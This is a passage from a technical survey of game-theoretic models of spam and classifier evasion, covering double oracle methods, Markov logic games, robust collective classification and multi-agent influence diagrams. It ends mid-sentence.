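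NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time method unless P = NP, but it does not prove that the time needed is exponential. The exponential time hypothesis is the stronger claim that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, does need exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation by one of its models, which found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the proof checker Lean confirmed a time bound slightly weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper but still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. The algorithm takes more than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open and the NP-hardness results above are unaffected.

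### When nobody can write out the table

The table for the 10-word filter has 2^1024 rows, so a method that runs in time polynomial in the table's size is of little use. A short program can still compute any single payoff. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, by Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, shows that computing the exact value of a game described by such a program is EXP-complete. No method can therefore solve all such games in time polynomial in the program's length, whether or not P = NP. Particular games can still be easy, as the reduction to thresholds shows.

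Even in an enormous game, a player can do nearly as well as possible by mixing relatively few strategies, but finding those strategies is difficult. Fortnow and colleagues cite a theorem about zero-sum games in which every payoff is 0 or 1. If neither player has more than N strategies, each can come within ε of the best expected payoff it can guarantee by choosing with equal probability among about ln N/(2ε²) of them. When N = 2^10240 and ε = 0.1, about 355,000 strategies are enough.

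The double oracle method tries to do this by building up a small table. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced it for zero-sum games in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response.

1. Start with one strategy for each player.
2. Find an equilibrium of the small game that contains only the strategies collected so far.
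3. For each player, find a best response to the other's mixture among all the strategies in the full game.
4. Add these best responses to the small game and repeat. Stop when neither is new.

When the method stops, neither player has a better strategy in the full game, so the equilibrium of the small game is also an equilibrium of the full one. Each round also bounds the value of the game. The attacker's best response shows what the defender's current mixture guarantees, and the defender's best response shows the most that any mixture could guarantee. If these figures are 0.62 and 0.65, the defender can stop early and lose at most 0.03.

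McMahan and colleagues tested the method on a robot that had to cross a room while an opponent placed hidden sensors. A standard shortest-path algorithm found the robot's best responses. On a grid of 135 by 113 squares with 92 possible sensor placements, the method took 30 rounds and 18.3 seconds, while solving the whole game as a linear program took 8,713 seconds. The linear program ran short of memory, which exaggerates the difference, but even on the smallest problem the method took 1.9 seconds and the linear program took 56.8. Finding paths for the robot took at least 90% of the method's running time, so the method would be much less attractive if best responses were hard to compute.

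### When the small game grows large

The method always stops because the game is finite, but it may have to add every strategy first. It cannot avoid this if the equilibrium uses them all. For example, if one player picks a string of k zeros and ones and the other tries to guess it, both must choose among all 2^k strings with equal probability at equilibrium. An approximate equilibrium is much easier to reach, because the most either player can gain by switching strategies shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds.

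*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) shows that the double oracle algorithm can also be slow when the equilibrium uses only one strategy per player. In its example, each player picks a number, and the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. At equilibrium, both players pick the highest number available. But if both start at 0, the best response is 1, then 2, and so on, so the algorithm adds every number. There are 2^k numbers with k binary digits, so each extra digit doubles the number of rounds.

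Evasion could cause similarly slow progress. If each disguise changes just enough to pass the current filter, and each new filter changes just enough to catch it, the method may collect many nearly identical strategies before it reaches the ones that matter. Slumbers, Tian and colleagues (2021) propose a variant for zero-sum games whose performance guarantee depends on the number of strategies it uses rather than the total number available, so it is most useful when few are used.

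When the full game is non-zero-sum, each small game is general-sum, so finding its equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and the equilibrium the method reaches can depend on where it started. Zhang and Sandholm also give a non-zero-sum example in which the method takes exponentially many rounds if the starting strategies and the choices among equilibria are unfavourable. A defender who moves first needs a different method for adding strategies, because the best commitment may not be a best response to any attacker strategy. In Naveiro and Ríos Insua's example, the defender should commit to d = −3.5, but if the attacker's choice were fixed, a lower d would always be better.

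Even a zero-sum game can be hard to solve when best responses are fast to compute. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) consider games with N strategies per player in which an oracle finds any best response in constant time. They prove that approximating the game's value takes time roughly proportional to the square root of N in the worst case, compared with N when the solver can only look up individual payoffs. With 2^1024 strategies, that is on the order of 2^512 steps, which is infeasible. A solver therefore has to use special structure in the game, as Brückner and Scheffer did when they reduced the attacker's response to a single number per email.

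## Attacker strategies as weights in a log-linear model

In some games, each player's payoff is a sum of small parts, and a solver can use this structure. A web spammer, for example, gains something for each page that a search engine fails to catch and loses something for each word changed. A log-linear model scores a state in the same way, by a weighted sum of its features. Lowd listed the representation of strategies as an open question and named weights, decision nodes and distributions as candidates. With weights, the model stores each player's payoffs, and a player's strategy is the action that scores highest. These weights are different from the probabilities in a mixed strategy, which are sometimes also called weights.

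### From probabilities to payoffs

A Markov logic network is a set of logical formulas, each with a numerical weight. Domingos and Lowd explain in *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic* (2019) that the formulas act as soft constraints. Violating a formula makes a state less probable but not impossible, and a larger weight reduces the probability more.

Take three formulas with invented weights:

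- A page containing the word "casino" is spam: 2
- Linked pages have the same label: 1
- A page is not spam: 0.5

Suppose page A contains "casino", page B does not, and A links to B. Inserting the page names into the formulas gives ground formulas, such as "if A contains 'casino', A is spam". The score of a labelling is the total weight of the ground formulas that are true under it. The table omits any weight common to all labellings.

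| Page A | Page B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| spam | spam | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| spam | not spam | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| not spam | not spam | 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 |
| not spam | spam | 0.5 |

The probability of a labelling is proportional to e raised to its score, so the first row is about 1.65 times as probable as the second. MAP inference looks for the highest-scoring state, which here labels both pages as spam. Page B gets that label only because of the link.

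Nath and Domingos (2009), in *A Language for Relational Decision Theory*, gave each formula a utility as well as a weight. A decision-maker receives the utility whenever a ground version of the formula is true. In their example, a company decides which members of a social network to advertise to. The formula "this person buys" has a positive utility and "we advertise to this person" has a negative one. The weights describe how buying spreads between people who trust each other, so the company has to average its utility over all possible outcomes.

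Lowd and colleagues simplify the problem by removing chance, so every fact is either known in advance or chosen by a player. Let φ(a) be the vector counting the true ground versions of each formula when the player takes action a, and let u be the vector of the formulas' utilities. The player wants the action with the highest u·φ(a). Finding it is a MAP problem with utilities in place of probability weights.

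Existing MAP solvers can therefore search for the best actions, but the search can still be hard. *Encoding Markov Logic Networks in Possibilistic Logic* (2015) reports that deciding whether a statement holds in every MAP state is complete for a class that contains all of NP. Lowd and colleagues planned to build on the solver in *RockIt* (2013), which uses symmetry and parallel computation to speed up MAP inference.

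### Adding an opponent

Lowd and colleagues' main example is a spammer who modifies web pages before a search engine labels them. Let a be the spammer's modifications and b the engine's labelling. Write u_S for the spammer's utilities and u_E for the engine's. The spammer's problem is:

- choose a and b to maximize u_S·φ(a, b)
- subject to u_E·φ(a, b) ≥ u_E·φ(a, b′) for every other labelling b′

The constraints ensure that b is the labelling the engine would choose. With thirty pages and two possible labels for each page, there are about a billion labellings, and so about a billion constraints.

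To avoid this, Lowd and colleagues keep only one constraint, which compares b with a reference labelling r, for which they use the true labels. The spammer then looks for modifications and a labelling that the engine scores at least as high as the true labels.

A Lagrangian relaxation moves this constraint into the objective. It multiplies the engine's preference for b over r by a number λ, which is zero or more, and adds the result to the spammer's payoff:

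u_S·φ(a, b) + λ[u_E·φ(a, b) − u_E·φ(a, r)]

Collecting the terms gives

(u_S + λu_E)·φ(a, b) − λu_E·φ(a, r).

For a fixed λ, this is a single MAP problem with two copies of each formula. The copy for the engine's response is weighted by the spammer's utility plus λ times the engine's, and the copy for the reference is weighted by minus λ times the engine's utility. The reference copy is needed because the spammer's modifications also change the true labels' score.

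The combined weights in Lowd and colleagues' paper have the signs of λ reversed. The paper gives u_S − λu_E for the response and +λu_E for the reference. These weights do not follow from the paper's Lagrangian, and they reward the spammer for planning on labels that the engine would reject.

### One web page

Suppose a spammer has one page. The engine scores "spam" 2 points above "not spam" if the page is unmodified and 1 point below it if the page is modified. The spammer gains 3 if the page goes undetected and loses 1 by modifying it. The reference is the true label, "spam".

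| Page | Label | Spammer's payoff | Engine's preference over "spam" | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | spam | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unmodified | not spam | 3 | −2 | 3 − 2λ |
| Modified | spam | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Modified | not spam | 2 | 1 | 2 + λ |

The spammer would prefer the second row, but the engine would never give an unmodified page that label. The best achievable result is to modify the page, for a payoff of 2. The relaxation finds this answer when 2 + λ exceeds 3 − 2λ, or λ > 1/3. With the printed signs, the second row would score 3 + 2λ and the fourth 2 − λ, so the solver would choose the impossible second row for every λ.

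The highest combined score is also an upper bound on the spammer's payoff, since the added term is never negative for a pair that satisfies the constraint. The bound is lowest at λ = 1/3, where the second and fourth rows both score 7/3. This is 1/3 more than the spammer can get, because the solver has to fix λ before it searches. If λ could be set separately for each row, a large value would rule out the second row and λ = 0 would give the fourth row its true payoff of 2.

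Suppose the spammer has three identical, unlinked pages, modifies two of them, and plans on the engine labelling all three "not spam". The engine's preference for this labelling over the truth is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, because the two modified pages offset the unmodified one. This satisfies the single constraint. The planned payoff is 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, which gives the figure of 7/3 per page.

The real engine would catch the unmodified page, so this plan earns only 4, while modifying all three pages would earn 6. Dropping constraints therefore produced a poor attack and overestimated its payoff, and a defender relying on this prediction would prepare for the wrong pages. The defender can discover the error by running the engine on the predicted pages, which gives the plan's true payoff.

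Lowd and colleagues suggest adding more reference labellings when one is not enough. In this example, a reference that labels only the unmodified page as spam would rule out the plan. But the solver could then leave a different page unmodified, so each page would need its own reference. Links between pages create more combinations to exclude. A single reference works best if the labellings that the engine scores highly are all similar.

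### Who moves first

The spammer moves first in this game and the engine follows, whereas the defender moves first in most Stackelberg models of evasion. The difference is smaller than it looks because the engine's owner chose the formula weights before the spammer moved, and the engine only applies them. The spammer therefore faces the usual problem of evading a fixed classifier, except that predicting the classifier's output requires solving an optimization problem, since the labels of linked pages depend on one another.

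Lowd and colleagues use the weights that the engine learned for labelling as its utilities, so its highest-utility response is the labelling it considers most probable. Those weights need not match the owner's payoffs, which include the loss from hiding an honest page. An owner who wanted to allow for spammers would have to choose new weights while anticipating their modifications, which adds another level to the problem.

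### Training a classifier for linked pages

Lowd and colleagues' paper reports no experiments, but Torkamani and Lowd had already tested a special case of the training problem. In *Adversarial Relational Learning with Antagonistic Costs*, they modelled web spam as a zero-sum game and let the two players respond to each other in turn. They averaged the learner's weights over the rounds, but the results still oscillated instead of settling at an equilibrium.

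*Convex Adversarial Collective Classification* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2013) then replaced the back-and-forth with a single optimization problem. Collective classification means labelling connected objects together, as in the example with pages A and B. The attacker can change up to D attributes in total, for instance by adding or deleting words, and tries to do as much damage as possible. It has no costs or other aims, so the game is again zero-sum.

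Torkamani (2013) sets out the details in a project report with the same title. The true labelling should outscore every alternative by at least the number of labels on which the two differ, whatever the attacker changes. If x is the altered data, y an alternative labelling and t the true one, the defender's loss is the largest value of

score(x, y) − score(x, t) + number of labels on which y and t differ.

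The defender chooses weights that keep both this loss and the squared weights small. The attacker's search for the worst x and y sits inside the defender's problem. Torkamani removes it in three steps:

1. Replace each product of an attribute and a label, or of two labels, with a new variable that can be no larger than either factor.
2. Allow fractions, so that the attacker can partly change a word and a page can be partly spam. The attacker's problem is now a linear program.
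3. Replace that program with its dual, a minimization problem with the same optimal value. Defender and dual are now both minimizing, so a solver can handle them as one problem.

The result is a convex quadratic program whose number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of objects and links. The method requires that links only make identical labels more likely, so it would not work for patterns such as fraudsters who trade mainly with honest-looking accomplices.

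### When the convex program is exact

Allowing fractions could make the defender guard against attacks that nobody can carry out. Torkamani states a theorem that this never happens with two classes and non-negative weights, because the attacker then always has a best solution in whole numbers. On this basis, Torkamani and Lowd say that their program guarantees optimal weights.

A counterexample to the theorem needs only one page. Suppose the page is spam and contains three words, each of which adds 1 to the score for "spam". Nothing adds to the score for "not spam", and the attacker may delete one word. After any deletion, "spam" still leads by 2, which is more than the required margin of 1, so no real attack causes a loss.

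The linear program also lets the attacker delete a third of each word and compare the true labelling with one that is two-thirds "spam" and one-third "not spam". A word's contribution to a labelling's score is limited by how much of the word remains or how much of the label is "spam", whichever is smaller. Both are 2/3 for the mixed labelling, so it scores 3 × 2/3 = 2, the same as the true labelling. The labellings differ by a third of a label, so their scores should differ by 1/3, and the program counts a loss of 1/3.

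No choice of weights can remove this imaginary loss, which can distort training. If the defender trained on this page alone with a very high penalty on losses, the program would give each word a weight of 1/3, but keeping the full margin after a real deletion requires a weight of 1/2.

The proof goes wrong when it replaces the limit on changes with a penalty per change, the same Lagrangian step that left a gap in the web-page example. The argument works for an attacker who faces a fixed penalty for each change instead of a limit. With a fixed limit, a mixture of attacks can look better than any single attack, and the program may allow such a mixture. The program never underestimates the worst real attack, so it remains a conservative approximation, but its weights are not guaranteed to be optimal.

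### Results on blogs and news

Torkamani tested the method on three kinds of data:

- **Synthetic graphs.** Ten graphs had 100 objects each. Half the objects had almost uninformative attributes, so a classifier had to use their links. On average, seven of an object's eight neighbours shared its class.
- **Political blogs.** The task was to label blogs as liberal or conservative from 100 words and the links between blogs. Training used text from early May 2012 and testing used text from late May.
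- **Reuters news.** Articles belonged to one of four topics, with 200 words as attributes. Each article had links to the two most similar ones.

The comparison included an ordinary SVM, the minimax filter Invar-SVM, and an associative Markov network, which uses links but does not account for an attack. The simulated attacker knew each model's weights and could make a limited number of attribute changes, up to 25% of the number of attributes in the data.

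The new method had the lowest error at almost every level of attack. Training it against an attacker with a 20% budget raised its error on unaltered data by less than 1% for the synthetic graphs and Reuters, and slightly lowered it for the blogs. Random changes of the same size did little harm to any method. However, the attacker in the tests used the same linear program as the attacker in training, so the tests favoured the new method.

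The ordinary network's results show that links can become a weakness. It did better than Invar-SVM under weak attacks, but its error on the blogs jumped once the attacker could change enough words. In one or two of the eight test runs, so many blogs had the wrong label that the links spread the mistakes to their neighbours, and the network did worse than an SVM that ignored links. On Reuters, the new method's solutions contained no fractions, even though the theorem does not cover four classes.

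### Attackers who change the links

Torkamani and Lowd's attacker cannot add or remove links, although web spammers add links to their own sites in blog comments. Zhou and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*, extended the method to attackers who change links but not words. The score then contains products of three choices: the labels of two objects and whether a link joins them.

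Zhou and Vorobeychik also allow fractions and take the dual, but they present the result only as an upper bound on the defender's true objective. They prove that the best value of the bound exceeds the true optimum by at most

(K + 3)/(K + 4) × C × number of links × largest link weight,

where K is the number of classes and C is the penalty on the defender's loss. This formula is for an attacker who only deletes links. With two classes the fraction is 5/6, so the guarantee is weak for a network with thousands of links.

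In practice the method did better than the guarantee suggests. Zhou and Vorobeychik tested it on news articles, university web pages and two collections of scientific papers, with 852 to 1,192 objects in each. Changing a small share of the links made an ordinary associative network less accurate than an SVM that ignored links. The robust version remained more accurate than the SVM even when the attacker changed a relatively large share. The attacks did more harm when the words were less informative, since the classifier then relied more on links.

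### Replacing the attacker with a penalty

Robust training tends to even out the weights, and Lowd describes later work with Torkamani that uses this directly. Instead of choosing individual words to change, the attacker shifts the difference between two labellings' formula counts by a list of amounts δ, whose absolute values add up to at most B. The most this can change the difference in scores is

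largest w·δ = B × largest absolute weight,

since the attacker does best by spending the whole budget on the formula with the largest weight.

Training against this attacker is therefore the same as ordinary training with an added penalty on the largest weight, and requires no simulated attacker. However, δ need not correspond to any set of words a spammer could change, so the defender may again be guarding against impossible attacks.

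The penalty also doesn't represent the attacker's goals. Torkamani (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Approaches for Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, calls the attacker in a zero-sum game antagonistic, and the experiments on linked data all used such attackers. The spammer in the 2014 paper has separate utilities and is more like a real spammer, but nobody in this line of work has reported testing that game.

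### What the weights leave out

The model's most important omission is chance. Suppose an undetected page earns the spammer 9 if its topic becomes popular, which happens a third of the time, and nothing otherwise. The average gain is 3, so the spammer should not disguise the page if doing so costs 4. But if the topic's popularity were one more variable in the MAP problem, the solver would set it to "popular", as if the spammer could choose it, and return a profit of 5.

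The correct calculation multiplies each formula's utility by the expected number of its ground versions that are true, and sums the results. This requires probabilities, which in some models are much harder to compute than a single best state. For example, MAP inference takes polynomial time in two-label networks whose links favour identical labels, whereas computing probabilities in a general Markov network is #P-complete, according to Domingos and Lowd. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions and are at least as hard as those in NP.

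Nath and Domingos approximate the expected utilities by passing messages between neighbouring variables, and recompute only the parts of the network that a new action affects. In their advertising example, with 75,000 people, this method performed about as well as methods designed for that problem. But the company in that example had no opponent. With one, the solver would have to compute expected utilities for both players and check that each response is the opponent's best on average. Lowd and colleagues leave combining the approximation with a two-player game to future work.

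## Attacker strategies as decision nodes in an influence diagram

The MAP solver in the last example went wrong because it let the spammer choose whether a topic became popular. An influence diagram avoids this by using different kinds of node for chance events and decisions. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended these diagrams from one decision-maker to several.

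The diagram has three kinds of node. A chance node has a probability distribution that depends on its parents, which are the nodes with edges into it. A decision node belongs to a player, who sees the values of its parents before choosing its value. A utility node also belongs to a player and turns the values of its parents into a number. A player's payoff is the sum of the numbers from that player's utility nodes.

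If no edge runs from popularity to the disguise decision, the spammer in the example has to decide without knowing whether a page's topic is popular, and the best choice is to disguise nothing, for a payoff of 0. With the edge, the spammer disguises only the third of pages whose topics are popular. Each of those yields 9 minus 4 for the disguise, so the average payoff is 5/3, or about 1.67, per page.

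### Drawing the spam filter

For a filter without an opponent, the true class of a message influences its wording, the defender sees the wording and picks a label, and the defender's payoff depends on the label and the true class. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, add an attacker between the wording and the label:

| Node | Kind | Parents |
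|---|---|---|
| True class | chance | none |
| Original message | chance | true class |
| Attack | attacker's decision | true class, original message |
| Altered message | chance | original message, attack |
| Label | defender's decision | altered message |
| Defender's payoff | utility | true class, label |
| Attacker's payoff | utility | true class, label, attack |

The altered message is a chance node, although the original message and the attack determine it completely. If the true class is honest mail, the attacker's only option is to leave the message alone. Once both players have fixed their strategies, the decision nodes behave like chance nodes too. The diagram is then a Bayesian network, a standard probability model from which a program can compute each player's average payoff.

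### Who sees what

In this diagram, the defender's decision is a label for a single message. To show who moves first, the diagram needs a separate decision node for the choice of the whole filter. The filter and the altered message then determine the label. If no edge joins the filter to the attack, neither player sees the other's choice, so they in effect choose at the same time. An edge from the filter to the attack means the attacker sees the filter before responding, which makes the defender's choice a commitment.

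*A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (Wang and Neil, 2021) gives numbers for a small diagram with such an edge. A company can spend 100 to defend a system, and a successful attack costs it 200. An attack costs the attacker 100 and earns 200 if it succeeds, which happens 80% of the time against an undefended system and 20% of the time against a defended one. The attacker therefore gains 60 on average by attacking an undefended system and loses 60 on average by attacking a defended one. The company chooses to defend because it then loses only the 100 it spends, since nobody will attack, while it would expect to lose 160 if it left the system undefended.

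Without the edge, the only equilibrium is mixed. The company defends half the time, the attacker strikes five times in six, and the company loses 133 on average. Being seen to defend is therefore worth 33 to the company.

As in the earlier game with a lenient and a strict filter, the company would do even better by committing to a probability of defending and keeping each draw secret. Defending slightly more than half the time would deter attacks at an average cost of just over 50. A diagram of this policy needs a decision node whose values are probabilities, followed by a chance node whose outcome the attacker cannot see.

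### One rule for every situation

A decision rule gives a probability distribution over a player's actions for each combination of values that the player might see. A strategy consists of one such rule for each of the player's decision nodes.

Suppose the attacker sees ten yes-or-no features of a spam message and can leave it alone, add innocent words, respell suspicious words, or do both. The features have 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations. A randomized rule assigns a probability to each of the four actions for every combination. The four probabilities add up to 1, so three numbers specify them, and the whole rule takes 3,072 numbers. A pure rule picks one action for each combination, and there are 4^1024 such rules, a number with 617 digits.

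A solver that works directly with the 3,072 probabilities therefore solves a much smaller problem than one that lists every pure rule as a row in a payoff table. But the number of situations still doubles with each added feature.

Some observations can be dropped from an influence diagram. In *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, Milch and Koller (2008) call a removal safe if every Nash equilibrium of the smaller diagram is also an equilibrium of the original. In their example, a robot wants to eat at the same restaurant as a movie star who wants to avoid it, and both can see which of two restaurants has the prettier sign. Neither can safely ignore the sign alone, because the other might be acting on it. But if both ignore it, neither gains by looking. Their algorithm therefore removes all the information edges and puts back only those that are useful.

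This can remove equilibria in which players use an irrelevant signal to coordinate, and Milch and Koller show that all the players sometimes prefer the removed equilibrium. For a spam filter, the method helps little with the words, because nearly every word is evidence about the true class and the defender therefore has a reason to look at it.

### When one decision relies on another

Koller and Milch's main idea is strategic relevance. A decision D relies on another decision D′ if changing the rule at D′ can make a previously optimal rule at D suboptimal.

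In an example from "Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games", Alice considers poisoning a tree in Bob's yard that blocks her view of the ocean. Bob cannot tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is sick and can call a tree doctor. Alice's decision relies on Bob's, since poison is less useful if he is likely to call the doctor. Bob's decision does not rely on Alice's, because once he sees that the tree is sick, its chances of survival are the same whatever made it sick.

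In a simple card game, by contrast, one player sees a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees only the bet before deciding whether to bet too. The second player's decision relies on the first player's rule for betting, because a bet reveals a good card if the first player bets only on good cards, but reveals nothing about the card if the first player always bets.

A spam filter is in the same position as the second card player. It sees the altered message, but it can't infer the true class from the wording without considering the spammer's rule for altering messages. In Lowd's toy filter, the word "Eugene" was good evidence of legitimate mail until spammers started adding it.

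Koller and Milch give a test for relevance that uses only the graph:

1. Add a new parent to D′, which stands for the rule used there.
2. Treat D and everything its player sees as known.
3. Check whether information can flow from the new parent to a payoff that D can affect.

Information flows through a node on a path unless the value of that node is known. The exception is a node that two arrows on the path point into, where information flows only if the value of that node or one of its descendants is known.

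The label relies on the attack because information can flow from the new parent of the attack to the defender's payoff. The path passes through the attack, the altered message, the original message and the true class, in that order. Two arrows meet at the altered message, and information can flow through it because the defender knows its value. The attack also relies on the label, because a path runs from the new parent of the label through the label to the attacker's payoff, and the attacker knows nothing on that path when choosing.

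The test is fast and never misses a case of relevance. But it ignores the probabilities and payoffs, so it can report relevance that a particular game does not have. In the earlier game where plain spam gave the spammer a higher payoff under either filter, the spammer's best choice did not depend on the filter, but the graph test would still report that it did. A solver that used the payoffs could find the spammer's best choice first and then the provider's.

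### Solving the game in pieces

A relevance graph has one node per decision and shows which decisions rely on which. Koller and Milch use it to split a game:

1. Put decisions into the same group if they rely on each other, directly or through other decisions.
2. Find a group that relies on no unsolved group, and compute an equilibrium for it alone.
3. Turn its decisions into chance nodes that follow the rules just found.
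4. Repeat until no groups are left.

They prove that the combined rules are a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, provided that players remember their earlier decisions and observations.

The test case is a road being built from north to south, with plots of land on both sides. As the road arrives, each owner chooses one of three types of building. An owner knows what the plot is suitable for and can see the two buildings immediately to the north. The payoff also depends on what is built to the south and across the road. Each decision therefore relies on the ones to the south and across the road, but not on the ones to the north, which the owner has already seen. The algorithm groups facing plots into pairs and solves the pairs from south to north.

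With only four plots, the game tree has 6,561 end points, and a table of pure strategies would need 3^60 (about 4 × 10^28) cells. Koller and Milch solved the game with 34 plots, whose tree has 3^68 end points, in about an hour and 21 minutes. The running time grew polynomially with the number of plots.

The result depends on each owner caring only about close neighbours. In a later version by Milch and Koller, owners can see every building to the north, so the number of situations grows exponentially along the road. Removing the ignorable observations brings the number back to 27 per owner.

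### The cycle between filter and attacker

The spam filter game does not split up like this, because the label and the attack rely on each other and so belong to one group, which is the whole game. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) describes the same kind of cycle in hiring. Applicants decide whether to go to university, and an algorithm that cannot observe how hard-working they are infers it from that choice.

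An edge from the filter to the attack breaks the cycle, because an attacker who can see the filter does not need to work out how the defender chose it. The table compares the three versions of the diagram for a filter that checks ten words.

| Defender's decision | Does the attack rely on it? | Does it rely on the attack? | Options at the defender's node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for each message | yes | yes | 2 |
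| Filter, unseen by the attacker | yes | yes | 2^1024 |
| Filter, seen by the attacker | no | yes | 2^1024 |

In the last version, a solver can find the attacker's best response to each filter and then choose the best filter, but it has 2^1024 filters to search. This is the same bilevel problem as in the Stackelberg models. The diagram gives the order of the calculation but doesn't make the search smaller. The first version has only two options per message but keeps the cycle.

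For a cyclic group, Koller and Milch build a game tree and pass it to a standard solver. With ten features and four possible attacks, the tree for the first version has at most 2 × 1,024 × 4 × 2 = 16,384 end points, which a computer can easily store. But finding an equilibrium of a non-zero-sum game is PPAD-complete in general, and with 1,000 features the tree is too large to build.

Koller and Milch left open whether a solver could use the structure inside a cycle. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (Blum, Shelton and Koller, 2011) presents an algorithm that does. The algorithm changes the game until it has an obvious equilibrium, then undoes the change in small steps and follows the equilibrium as it moves. Each step requires the rates at which payoffs change with the players' strategies. The algorithm computes these rates from the Bayesian network, which takes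 far less work than going through every branch of the game tree.

The method always finds at least one exact equilibrium, and it solved much larger games than earlier methods could. Blum and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a diagram has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, even if every node has only a few parents. A defender therefore cannot easily rule out the mismatches that can occur when a game has several equilibria.

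If the defender already has a fixed prediction of the attacker's rule, the problem simplifies to an ordinary influence diagram with one decision-maker. Researchers are still improving the methods for solving these diagrams. For instance, *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (Terho, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) turns the task into an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

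### Empty threats and unsent messages

An edge from the filter to the attack does not guarantee the Stackelberg outcome. Suppose the provider chooses its filter first in the earlier game, where plain spam always gives the spammer a higher payoff. In the Stackelberg outcome, the provider chooses the strict filter and gets −2, and the spammer gets 0. But suppose the spammer's rule is to send plain spam if the filter is lenient and disguised spam if it is strict. The provider then expects −4 from the lenient filter and −7 from the strict one, so it chooses the lenient filter and the spammer gets 4.

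This is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, but it depends on an empty threat by the spammer. If the provider did run the strict filter, the spammer would lose 1 by sending disguised spam and nothing by sending plain spam.

A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring an equilibrium in every part of the game that can be solved separately. Hammond and colleagues define these parts for multi-agent influence diagrams and show that a diagram can have more of them than the corresponding game tree, so the requirement can rule out more equilibria. In their example, two taxis choose in turn which of two hotels to wait at, and only one of the three pure equilibria is subgame perfect.

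Inside a cycle there are no smaller parts to check, so Hammond and colleagues use trembling-hand equilibrium. It requires each player's strategy to be the limit of strategies that are optimal when everyone occasionally makes mistakes. Suppose that nobody, honest or not, sends a certain wording at equilibrium. The filter's label for it then has no effect on the defender's payoff, and the filter may deliver it in a Nash equilibrium as long as the modelled spammer would not gain by sending it. If spammers occasionally send every possible wording by mistake and honest senders never use this one, the filter has to block it. Blocking it protects the defender against a spammer whose costs differ slightly from those in the model.

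Hammond and colleagues also released PyCID, a free Python program that draws relevance graphs and solves diagrams piece by piece. It passes cyclic groups of decisions to Gambit, an established program for solving games. They report that this is never slower than solving the full game tree and is often exponentially faster, but the speedup is small when the decisions form one large cycle.

Recent work has used the diagrams mostly to study the effects of changing part of a game. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) models deterrence with a diagram in which a defender sends an explicit or vague warning and an adversary then decides whether to attack. At the equilibrium, the adversary holds back only if the defender demonstrates strong capabilities, whether the warning is explicit or vague. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the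 diagrams to interventions in groups of agents that learn by trial and error.

### What the players know and remember

An equilibrium computed from a diagram assumes that both players know the whole diagram, including each other's payoffs and every probability, and that each knows the other knows it. Naveiro and colleagues consider this unrealistic in security, where opponents have good reason to hide this information. They keep the diagram but analyse it from the defender's side, treating the attacker's decision as a chance node.

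Other researchers keep both players as decision-makers but relax the assumptions about what they know. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) allows players to be uncertain or mistaken about the game and about each other's beliefs. A provider could then model a spammer who wrongly believes that last month's filter is still running. Interactive dynamic influence diagrams represent the game from one player's viewpoint and include models of the others. According to *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014), they are very hard to solve because the solver has to track the possible models of the other players as well as the state of the world.

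The second assumption, perfect recall, means that players remember everything they have seen and done. It holds automatically in the spam diagram, where each player makes one decision about one message. A real filter handles thousands of messages and may keep no record of them. Without a record, it cannot detect when a spammer resends a message it has already classified.

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) shows how forgetting can leave a game without an equilibrium. Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Bob has to submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, by which time he has forgotten it. He loses automatically if his two answers disagree. If he always gives the same answer, Alice can exploit it. If he tosses a fresh coin each time, his answers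 disagree half the time, and he wins only a quarter of the games. He would then do better to always give the same answer, which Alice could exploit again.

The game does have an equilibrium if Bob can toss one coin at the start and use the result for both answers, which lets him win half the time. Fox and colleagues call this a mixed policy, while a behavioural policy randomizes separately at every decision. An equilibrium always exists when mixed policies are allowed, but finding out whether there is one without them can be very hard. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that this is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

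A provider faces the same choice when it randomizes its filter. Drawing one filter on Monday and using it all week is a mixed policy, and drawing a new one for every message is a behavioural policy.

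## Attacker strategies as probability distributions

In a model of evasion, a probability distribution can represent the attacker's choice of how often each kind of data will appear, or the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's aims. Neither is a mixed strategy, although an attacker who chooses data distributions can also randomize among several of them.

### When the attacker chooses the data distribution

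A provider can judge a single message, but it can also judge an account after seeing everything the account has sent. Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, model the second kind of decision, with image forensics and biometrics in mind. A normal user generates n independent observations from a known distribution p. An attacker picks a distribution q from a set Q, at a cost c(q), and generates n independent observations from it. The defender sees all n observations and decides once whether to raise an alarm. The payoffs are:

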